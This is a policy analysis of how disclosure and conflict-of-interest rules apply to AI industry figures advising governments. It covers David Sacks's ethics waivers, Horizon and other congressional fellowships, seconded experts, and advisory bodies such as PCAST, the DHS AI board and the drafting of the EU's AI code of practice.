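Trump announced Sacks's appointment on 5 December 2024. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* that Sacks would not have to sell his assets or publish a list of them, but would have to stay out of matters that affected his holdings. Sacks had wanted to divide his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, and said the dual role was "exactly what I requested."

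Sacks had too many technology investments to run AI policy without handling matters that affected them, so he needed ethics waivers. The White House granted him two in March 2025.

The first, dated 5 March, covered crypto. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. His remaining stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets, so the White House counsel, David Warrington, found them "not so substantial" as to affect his service. Warrington also argued that the job needed someone with hands-on experience. NBC Los Angeles' *How the White House is handling Elon Musk and potential conflicts* quotes his view that such expertise would be "exceedingly difficult" to find if the White House ruled out executives, founders and investors.

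The 3.8% is hard to interpret because the total value of his investment assets is secret. If they came to $2 billion, a common estimate of his net worth, the remaining stakes could be worth up to $76 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) for the total in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She pointed out that the public could not verify the waiver's figures while his financial disclosure form stayed private.

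The second waiver covered AI. Sacks and Craft had sold, or were selling, stakes in companies including Meta, Amazon and Musk's xAI. The White House posted this waiver on 13 June (Axios, 2025), at least ten weeks after granting it. In the meantime, Sacks had flown to the Middle East and struck a deal to send 500,000 AI chips, mostly Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. His spokeswoman said none of his holdings benefited from the deal. The delay was probably lawful, since the White House has to release a waiver only on request, but it meant that in May there was no published list of the AI companies he still had stakes in.

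### What the Times found, and Sacks's reply

The waivers list companies that Sacks kept, so the Times could count them in late 2025. It found 708 technology investments, held directly or through Craft, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. The White House had classed only 11 of the 449 as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware. It listed Palantir, for example, as "software as a service".

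Much of this gap comes from different definitions of an AI company. The Times included companies that promoted AI products or had AI in their names, which by 2025 described a large part of the software industry. The White House said many of the software companies made no material use of AI in their core business, but conceded that many probably would in future. The broader count seems more useful for judging a conflict, since an adviser who promotes AI across the economy can affect companies whether or not AI is central to their business. However, it makes Sacks sound more like a specialist AI investor than he was.

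The waivers did not give the value of Sacks's remaining AI and crypto stakes or the dates on which he sold the others. Without the dates, a reader can't tell whether he sold his Meta shares before or after a decision that moved their price.

One of the few reliable figures came from filings required by securities law. BitGo, a crypto company, filed to go public in September 2025, two months after Congress passed a stablecoin law that Sacks had promoted. The filings showed that Craft owned 7.8% of the company, a stake worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained no specific benefit for BitGo. That may be right, but outsiders could not have calculated the value of the stake without the filings.

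Sacks called the article's account false and hired a defamation law firm to write to the newspaper. On his podcast he said he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the job had "actually cost me a lot of money". He also said OGE had concluded he had no conflicts, as The Public's Radio's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* reports.

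His first point is plausible, since the investments he sold may well have kept rising in value. The second is harder to reconcile with the crypto waiver, which acknowledged that his work could affect the value of his investments. The waiver also said that OGE had been consulted but that the decision was the White House's. Perhaps Sacks meant that OGE saw no need for him to sell his remaining investments.

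Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. She criticised the White House's reasoning, which she could do because the White House had published it.

### Whom Sacks talked to

No comparable document covers Sacks's conversations. Three unnamed people told The Times that Sacks and Huang, who had not met before 2025, became close that spring. Nvidia said its main contact on foreign chip sales was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Without visitor logs, outsiders can't tell how often Huang saw Sacks or Lutnick.

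Sacks also initiated many of the contacts himself. A senior AI executive told Smith (2025), in *David Sacks' rules for success in Trump's Washington*, that Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan made more "proactive outreach" to the industry in a week than the Biden administration had in four years, though this was presumably an exaggeration. The companies' lobbying reports would probably not mention calls between Sacks and their chief executives.

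The AI summit of July 2025 was more public, except for its finances. Sacks first planned for his podcast, *All-In*, to host it alone. The podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. A second group joined as co-host after Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, objected. Sacks's spokeswoman said that no VIP reception took place and that the podcast lost money on the summit.

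Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the summit, and the organisers would not disclose how much the sponsors paid. Sacks convened the summit but two private groups hosted it, so it is debatable whether the lobbying rule on payments for officials' conferences applied.

### Counting to 130

Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress sent Sacks a letter on 17 September 2025 asking how many of his 130 permitted days he had used (Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). They calculated that he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The White House said it counted only the days when he did his government job. Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit.

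Where Sacks worked shouldn't affect whether a day counted toward his limit. Even an hour-long call from San Francisco about chip exports would probably count as a full day. The lawmakers asked for a list of his working days and whether he had taken meetings or answered official emails in California. Smith heard that Sacks carefully tracked his days in Washington and had days to spare. That suggests he took the limit seriously, but it doesn't show whether he also counted the days he worked in California.

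On 26 March 2026 Sacks said that he had reached the end of his time as an SGE, Reuters reported. He had been in the job for 14 months. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he did not serve his 130 days consecutively. The length of his stay therefore doesn't show that he broke the limit. But the White House did not publish a count of his days, so outsiders would have had difficulty telling whether he had.

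Sacks moved to co-chairing the president's science council, whose work falls under different disclosure rules. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described him as stepping back from day-to-day AI policy work.

### Elon Musk and the Army's executives

Musk disclosed less than Sacks, although he had far more at stake. While he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in early 2025, he kept his interests in Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. The White House said he would file a confidential financial report because he was unpaid and not a commissioned officer, a rank presidents give some senior aides (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, February 2025). He left at the end of May.

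The White House counsel's office told NBC that it had no waiver for Musk to disclose. Musk had instead promised to step back from potential conflicts. If he kept the promise, he may not have needed a waiver, but no general rule required the White House to publish a list of the matters he was avoiding. Critics can therefore examine the public document that allowed Sacks to work on matters touching his investments, but for Musk they have only his promise. Tesla's filings give his stake in that company, but xAI was privately owned.

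The wider group of advisers is also hard to trace. The administration had not published a list when Public Citizen's *Isn't That Special?* used court papers, public records and news reports to identify at least a dozen other SGEs in senior roles. Such roles used to be unusual. At the end of 2014, only about 3% of the government's 40,424 SGEs were experts or consultants who did not serve on federal boards.

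On the day the White House posted Sacks's second waiver, the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels. They formed Detachment 201, a reserve unit of senior advisers. *Army Launches Detachment 201* (U.S. Army, 2025) named them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company. Three more executives joined in June 2026.

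The public therefore knows who the officers are and where they worked when they joined. Their financial reports are confidential and go to the Army. An Army spokesman told DefenseScoop (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026) that lawyers review each task, that the officers must stay out of any matter affecting their financial interests, and that the law bars them from choosing suppliers.

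This sounds stricter than the account a year earlier. Military.com reported in *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) that the first four would not step back from business dealings with the Defense Department. The Army may have tightened its rules, or the two statements may concern different jobs, so that an executive could keep selling to the Pentagon for their company while avoiding the same subject in their Army work.

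Outsiders can't easily check either version. The Army credits the first group with influencing work on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defence against drones, but gives little detail and does not say which officer did what. Its chief technology officer gave one example, saying that Sankar could not deal with AI programmes and had helped with talent management instead. Analysing supply-chain data is close to what Palantir sells, so it would be useful to know who worked on the munitions supply chains.

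| | Sacks | Musk | Detachment 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial report | Confidential, to the White House | Confidential, to the White House | Confidential, to the Army |
| Handling of conflicts | Sales of assets and two published waivers | A promise to step back, with no waiver disclosed | Stepping back and legal review of tasks |
| General duty to publish contacts with companies | None | None | None |

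### Matt Clifford and Cédric O

Britain's closest equivalent to Sacks was Matt Clifford, who had co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investor in technology start-ups. He wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, and then advised Keir Starmer part-time on carrying it out until he left that summer.

Ministers usually fill such a role by direct appointment, and appointees must step back from matters in which they have a financial interest. That rule works well for a decision about a grant to one start-up, but less well for a national plan to build more data centres and have public services buy more AI, which could raise the value of almost any AI portfolio. An adviser can hardly withdraw from the whole plan, so the declaration of interests matters a great deal, yet the department does not have to publish it.

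Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder that Parliament exempted from freedom of information (FOI) law. Anyone could request the record of a meeting he held as Starmer's adviser from the government. If he had met the same company in his role as chair, the agency would not have had to answer a request for the record.

Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs until May 2022. In 2023 he became an adviser to Mistral, a new French AI developer, and a shareholder in the company. That September the French government appointed him to its committee on generative AI, alongside Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. O was also arguing publicly for lighter rules on AI models in the EU's AI Act, a position the government pressed in the negotiations that autumn.

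France's ethics authority, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life, had already considered O's move into consulting in 2022. It allowed the move on condition that for three years he did not lobby ministers who had served with him or officials who had worked under him. The condition covered approaches by O to the government. The government had approached him about the committee, so his seat there does not show that he broke the condition.

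His links to both Mistral and the committee were public, so critics could easily see the overlap. What he told French officials about the AI Act was much less visible, and the EU's transparency rules don't cover talks with national governments.

### What part-time status is for

Defenders of these arrangements argue that people who understand AI well have usually made money from it, and that forcing them to sell everything would leave governments with advisers who know the subject second-hand. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, recalls a senator asking Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money, and argues that competence is well worth some risk of conflict of interest. Sacks told her that Washington's think tanks were full of people with "little real-world experience, especially with technology".

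This argument has considerable merit. An investor who has watched hundreds of start-ups buy chips probably knows things about export controls that a career official doesn't. Some of Sacks's holdings were also stakes in private companies, which can be very hard to sell quickly at a fair price.

It is a reason to let such people serve while they keep some investments. It doesn't justify keeping their financial reports confidential or their meetings unlogged, and Shontell herself wants "radical transparency" from anyone close to the president. The better argument for confidentiality is that some experts would refuse the job if they had to publish their finances. They might then give the same advice without holding any post.

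### Advisers with no post

An official who wants to know whether a draft chip rule would work can phone an investor or a chief executive. Such calls are probably the least visible form of advice and may well be the most common.

US conflict-of-interest law applies to officers and employees of the government. Informal advisers who are neither don't have to file a financial report or step back from subjects that affect their shares. In 1977 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that an informal adviser to the president did not become a government employee by giving him personal advice, but did by coordinating the administration's work on an issue and running meetings of officials. Under that reasoning, Sacks could not have done his White House job as an informal adviser. An investor who only answered the president's questions about AI, however often, could probably stay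 outside the rules.

The US laws on lobbying and advisory committees would usually not cover the call either. The main exception is British ministers, who should report a call in their returns if it replaces a formal meeting. In Brussels, a Commissioner could treat an unplanned call as spontaneous, or as a request for expertise, and publish nothing. Anyone requesting a note of the call would first need to know whom the official had phoned.

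## Cases of fellows and secondees in government offices

A senator who wants to know whether a draft chip rule would work may be able to ask a technically trained fellow in the office instead of calling someone outside. The fellow can also write the briefing, attend the meeting with the chip maker and suggest changes to the bill. Someone other than the Senate often pays the fellow's salary.

### Outside pay in federal agencies

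US law generally makes it a crime for anyone but the government to pay an executive-branch official for government work. The ban, in section 209 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to both the payer and the official who accepts. It doesn't mention Congress. It exempts special government employees (SGEs) and anyone who serves without government pay, so an agency could appoint someone without paying them and let a foundation cover their salary.

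Nonprofits can also lend staff to agencies under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. Under the federal regulations in *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (eCFR, 2006), a nonprofit qualifies if one of its main functions is providing services such as research, advice or education to governments or universities. Companies are not among the eligible organizations. An assignment can last two years, with up to two more if everyone agrees. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost, according to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

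An AI company therefore can't lend an engineer under the IPA, but these rules don't stop it from funding a nonprofit that does. A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Assignment of employees from private sector organizations*, lets company staff work in an agency while keeping their company pay. Congress originally allowed new assignments under it for only five years, so most agencies may no longer be able to use it. The Defense Department has its own exchange programme with companies.

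According to OPM, the main conflict-of-interest statute also covers people on loan to the government. That would bar an engineer on loan from Nvidia from working on Nvidia's export licences. The statute restricts a fellow employed by a nonprofit much less, because the nonprofit probably owns no shares in AI companies, even if its donors do.

Each IPA assignment needs a written agreement. OPM wants it to record the job, its goals, who pays and which conflict-of-interest laws apply. An outsider could learn most things about a placement from such an agreement, though not who funds the nonprofit. The agency keeps a copy but has no general duty to publish it, so an outsider has to learn of the placement first and then make an FOI request to see the agreement.

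The US government doesn't know how many people it has on loan from outside employers. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared agencies' own figures with the central database of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). The Energy Department reported 53 people who had come in from outside between October 2015 and June 2019, but the database showed one. Agencies didn't have to report people on loan who stayed on their home employer's payroll. GAO asked OPM to start counting them, but OPM refused, calling it an unnecessary burden. OPM's *Appendix* to its budget papers confirms that it still has no plans to do so.

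### Outside pay in Congress

The regulations don't clearly show that the IPA also lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress, though press accounts of AI fellowships often say it does. The regulations list several bodies in the legislative branch, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not members' offices or committees. Fellowships in those offices and committees more likely depend on each chamber's own rules and on the fact that section 209 doesn't mention Congress.

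The Senate's rules come closest to requiring disclosure for fellows. Under Senate Rule 41, if someone works in a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay, their supervisor must tell the Ethics Committee who pays them and how much. These reports appear to be open to inspection at the Senate's public records office. A full-time fellow who stays longer than 90 days must also agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

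Under US House rules, an office may take fellows from programmes that are mainly educational, but may not give them duties that benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's own knowledge. This limit is stricter than the Senate's, at least on paper, but it does not make the sponsor's identity public.

Suppose a foundation gives $2 million to a nonprofit, which pays a fellow $130,000 to work for a senator. The Senate report should list the nonprofit and the $130,000, but it would not have to list the foundation or include any information about whom the fellow meets.

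### The Horizon fellowship

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon is a nonprofit that trains people with technical expertise, helps them find a post in a government office or think tank and pays them while they work there. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two fellows inside the closed AI Insight Forum in September 2023.

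Open Philanthropy funded the first fellows with nearly $3 million. The grant-maker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has long been concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

Open Philanthropy also had close ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy said the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that the staff member on Anthropic's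 board had no financial interest in the company.

The programme began with 15 fellows, whom Open Philanthropy announced in 2022. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to the Senate. By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to the call for applicants in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by the time the article appeared. A call for applicants on a Rutgers careers page lists the White House among past hosts.

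Horizon now also recruits at more senior levels. In its 2027 class, most fellows will earn $130,000, and senior fellows, who may advise decision-makers or lead projects, will earn at least $190,000. In summer 2026 Horizon advertised a separate AI security fellowship for people who could start in executive-branch offices almost immediately. Its senior posts pay $250,000 or more (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*). Pay for most civil servants is capped at just under $200,000.

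### What Horizon publishes

Horizon's website gives fellows' names, backgrounds and placements. Politico used it to find the fellow who had come from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's 2022 announcement gave similar detail. For example, one fellow left Nvidia to work for Heinrich on technology and the Senate AI Caucus. No general rule required either organisation to publish this information, which is a better public record of agency placements than the government's own.

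Horizon's funding is harder to trace. Its funders have included Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, which gave it $11.8 million in 2023. The two largest grants listed for 2024 in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, came from the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million, for the stated purpose of "HEALTH") and Vanguard Charitable ($3.4 million). Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a charity and then recommends where it should go. The filings name the charity but not the donor.

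It's also unclear which legal route some fellows take into agencies. The IPA requires a person to have held a career job with the lending organisation for at least 90 days, but Horizon starts paying fellows a full-time salary only when the placement begins. So another organisation may act as the employer, or the agency may use a different power, and the agreements would show which.

### Whether philanthropic money counts as industry access

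Philanthropic donors fund Horizon, and no AI company pays its fellows. Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government funding, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). People still dispute whether the fellowship gives the AI industry access to government, because some of the donors have had money or close associates in AI companies.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2023 that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could push Congress towards licensing requirements that only a few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, could afford to meet. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said no fellow should work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and called Horizon's placements a conflict of interest.

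Open Philanthropy replied that licensing would burden the largest developers most, since smaller ones would build less dangerous systems that didn't need a licence. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

The export control cases fit the theory of industry access even less well. Two of Horizon's own profiles describe fellows who worked on export controls, one at a House committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it. If the fellow did, the work didn't serve Nvidia, which wants to sell chips abroad, but it might have helped American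 AI companies that need more chips.

Horizon's main defence is that the host office is in charge. It says it takes no policy positions, doesn't send fellows to particular offices and leaves their work "fully supervised and directed by their host organization". Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who want to influence specific policies (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). Heinrich's office said the senator made the decisions and senior aides supervised his fellow.

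This is a good answer to the charge that Horizon gives fellows instructions, but a weaker one to the worry about who becomes a fellow, because a funder doesn't need to give instructions if the people it pays already tend to share its concerns. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon says it doesn't screen for beliefs about AI risk, and some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation.

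The fellowship lets a donor with strong views on AI, and ties to some AI companies, fund people in government whom the hosts choose and direct. "Industry access" is probably the wrong name for most of this, but the case for disclosure is the same whatever it is called. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked only for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Readers who knew the donors could decide how much their company ties matter.

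### Placements with company money

When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed to older programmes that also pay for fellows in Congress. One is TechCongress, whose 15 fellows for 2026 advise on subjects including AI and export controls, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. The other is run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress since the 1970s.

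In December 2023 Politico reported that AAAS had placed six AI fellows in the Senate with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Two of them worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. This is much closer to industry access than Horizon is, since the companies had a direct financial stake in the laws their money was helping the Senate write. But AAAS ran the programme, and it confirmed who the donors were, though the Senate's own reports might have named only AAAS. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* shows that Horizon has made grants to AAAS, so the two sources of money also mix.

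The Trump administration announced the US Tech Force in December 2025. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, to spend two years building software and AI systems for federal agencies. The government pays them. Companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir signed up as partners. They can nominate managers to take leave and join, and they agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards.

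A Tech Force manager on leave from Nvidia is a federal employee, so section 209 bars Nvidia from topping up the government salary. The conflict-of-interest statute also covers a future employer once the employee has an arrangement to return. The manager would need a waiver before working on a matter that affected Nvidia, and the public could request a copy. Agencies generally release employees' names, job titles and salaries on request, but these don't show which company someone came from or hopes to join.

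Presidential Innovation Fellows is an older and much smaller government programme of this kind. Its 2026 class has 17 technologists, some from leading companies, who will spend a year at ten agencies, according to Nextgov's *GSA announces latest cohort of Presidential Innovation Fellows* (2026).

In Britain, Meta alone funded a scheme to place AI experts in government for a year, giving $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. The fellowships were due to begin in January 2026, and the fellows would publish their code, according to Think Digital Partners' *Meta funds 1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government* (2025). They would use openly available models such as Meta's Llama, according to Government Transformation's *Government launches $1 million fellowship to supercharge public sector AI*.

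Meta has an interest in the fellows' work, because a department that builds its tools on Llama may keep using it. Publishing the code lets outsiders see which model a fellow chose, which is more than most disclosure rules would show. The code wouldn't show whether Meta's staff had advised on the choice. The British lobbying register wouldn't cover the arrangement either.

| | Horizon | AAAS AI fellows | US Tech Force | Meta-funded UK fellowship |
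|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Foundations and individual donors | AAAS, with support from five technology companies | US government | Meta |
| Size | Over 100 fellows and alumni | Six in 2023 | About 1,000 planned | $1 million |
| Work | Policy on AI, biotechnology and other technologies | AI policy in the Senate | Software and AI for agencies | AI tools for public services |
| Conflict rules | Those of the host agency or chamber | Senate code of conduct | Federal conflict-of-interest law | Those of the host department |
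| Public record | Names and placements, but not all donors | Company donors, confirmed to a reporter | Names and job titles on request | Funder and the finished code |

### Seconded experts in Brussels

The European Commission's nearest equivalent is the seconded national expert, who usually comes from a national ministry or other public body. The employer keeps paying the expert's salary, and the Commission pays an allowance. Experts must work only in the Commission's interest and take no instructions from their employer. An AI company can't ordinarily lend staff this way, but a government close to its national AI company could send an official to the unit drafting a rule, and the Commission's meeting log wouldn't cover what the official told colleagues there.

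The European Parliament has a more useful rule, which requires members to declare any staff or financial support they receive from third parties for their political work and to name the source. Parliament publishes the declarations, so the public should be able to find out if an AI company paid for an assistant in a member's office. British MPs must likewise register staff whom a company lends them, with the company's name and the value of the help. Neither duty applies to government departments or the Commission, although officials there may have more influence over the details of a rule.

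### What a rule would need to require

Lobbying rules in Washington, Brussels and London do not treat a fellow as a lobbyist, because the fellow works for the public office rather than for a client or company that wants to influence it. If a registered lobbyist from a Senate fellow's old company takes the fellow to lunch, the company's next LDA report may list the Senate, but not the fellow. If an engineer from the company goes instead, there may be nothing to report. A fellow in a British department or a Commission unit is usually too junior to be covered by the rules on publishing meetings.

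A transparency rule for fellows and secondees would have to start with disclosure of the placement itself. The host office could publish the fellow's name, dates, subjects and previous employer, any right to return to that employer, and who pays the fellow. This would take little extra work, since Horizon and TechCongress already publish much of this information and agencies hold the rest in their IPA agreements. Some posts in intelligence or defence would need an exemption.

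If the payer is a nonprofit, the rule would have to require disclosure of its main donors too, including the people behind donor-advised funds. Some donors would object, and a few might stop giving. One compromise would be to cover only donors who give more than a set share of the nonprofit's income, such as a tenth, and only organisations that place people in government.

Contact during the placement is the hardest part to regulate. Asking a 26-year-old fellow to log every conversation would be excessive when the senator doesn't have to log any. A narrower rule could require fellows to log only meetings about government business with their funder or former employer. It would cover the two lunches, whoever attended from the company.

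The entries would also need to stay public after the placement ends. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy and government, and the Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow permanently. Once a government office hires a fellow, the government pays the salary and a list of current fellows would no longer include that person, who may by then have more say over the bill.

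## Cases of advisory councils and drafting groups

A presidential advisory council begins with a published executive order, whereas no US law requires the government to list the fellows in its offices. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) also requires the council to have a charter, hold public meetings and keep minutes. AI executives' contact with officials should therefore be better documented on such a council than at a dinner. How much better depends on who chose the members, whether their interests are public, whether outsiders can attend and which papers the council publishes.

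### The president's science council

President Trump set up the current President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) on 23 January 2025. Under his order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), he appoints the members from outside government, who serve unpaid. The Energy Department funds the council, and the energy secretary carries out most of the president's duties under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA).

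Trump named the council's first 13 members 14 months later, on 25 March 2026. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. No one from Anthropic is on the list, and Goldman (2026) points out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman are also absent.

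*White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that only one of the 13 PCAST members, the physicist John Martinis, is a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served were university scientists and only two were chief executives. Heads of research or chief technology officers had usually represented companies. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, describes the other 12 current members as executives or venture capitalists with significant investments in AI companies or projects. The 12 include the heads of a nuclear company and a fusion start-up, presumably counted because data centres need electricity.

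FACA requires a committee's points of view to be fairly balanced. The order allows 24 members, including the co-chairs, so Trump could appoint nine more. The White House said in March that more appointments would follow.

The members' employers are publicly known, but their financial holdings are not. The order refers to "distinguished individuals and representatives". Under ethics law, members who sit as individuals are normally special government employees (SGEs), whose financial reports would be confidential here, while members who represent an industry file no financial reports.

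The difference between a special government employee (SGE) and an industry representative matters for someone like Huang, who owns a large block of Nvidia shares. The exemption that lets committee members advise on general industry policy doesn't cover shares they own in their employer. If he is an SGE, he would probably need a waiver before advising on an export rule for AI chips, and the public could request a copy. If he represents the chip industry, he needs no waiver, so the public would have none to request.

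It is also unclear on what basis David Sacks co-chairs the council. The order gives his seat to the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto, a White House post he left in March 2026. *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (Sunil, 2026) still lists him as co-chair in November. Trump may have amended the order or appointed Sacks separately.

Under the order, the council is to "meet regularly". In the first week of November 2026, the American Institute of Physics was still expecting the council's first meeting, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026). According to the announcement, the council would advise a new White House task force on AI. The administration cancelled the meeting, which was due on Friday 6 November. The Energy Department's website briefly gave 13 November as the new date, but the department retracted it by email, Sunil reports.

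Rowe's *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (2026) links the cancellation to Democratic victories in that week's midterm elections. Sunil mentioned a fall in technology shares. The timing fits both explanations but is weak evidence for either.

More than seven months after the appointments, FACA had led to an announcement with a date and a subject, but no minutes, because the council had not met. Even the list of members came from a White House press release, *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). The order ends the council on 23 January 2027 unless the president extends it.

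The law led to much more disclosure when the council's predecessor met under President Biden. The Department of Energy's notice *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* listed the hours of a November 2022 meeting and where the public could find the link, and disclosed that part of the meeting would be closed. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), the minutes of a two-day meeting in May 2023, names the 27 members who attended, including Su; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer; and William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist.

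### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chose its 22 members, who included Altman, Huang, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai. The board also included the heads of an airline and an oil company, civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat.

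This was a broader mix than the science council has, although FACA did not require it. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act lets the secretary exempt an advisory committee from FACA, and Mayorkas used that power. The section still requires a Federal Register notice of the committee's purpose and membership. The public could find out who sat on the board but had no right to attend meetings or inspect minutes, and members did not have to publish their investments. Anyone who wanted more had to make an FOI request to the department.

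Some secrecy is justified, because people can't usefully discuss how an AI system might help someone attack a power station if the attacker can listen in. But FACA already allows closed meetings. The exemption also removes the requirements to give notice, keep minutes and explain closures in writing, which is more than security requires.

In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that sets out voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and others. Readers cannot tell from the framework whether the AI developers on the board wanted lighter responsibilities for developers.

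The board lasted about nine months. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it, and the department ended all memberships of its advisory committees.

Although exempt from FACA, the board left a larger public record than the science council has so far. The board met and contributed to a public report within seven months of its announcement. FACA gives outsiders a right to attend a council's meetings but does not require a president to hold any.

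### Drafting the EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. The companies therefore had a strong interest in the code's wording, and from September 2024 the European Commission's AI Office let them take part in drafting it.

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts, most of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The chairs and vice-chairs had to turn everyone's comments into a text. The AI Office published their names and biographies, so outsiders could at least look for ties to the companies.

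The Commission counted nearly 1,000 participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, says that nearly 400 organisations took part, chosen from more than 1,000 that had expressed an interest. The two figures may count different things, since an organisation could send several people. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and they carried out the investigation shortly before the code's deadline of May 2025. They interviewed people involved in the drafting, some anonymously, and obtained lobbying papers that companies had sent to national governments.

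According to the investigation, model providers could attend dedicated workshops with the chairs, while the other 350 or so organisations could not. US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, which included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with European developers such as Mistral.

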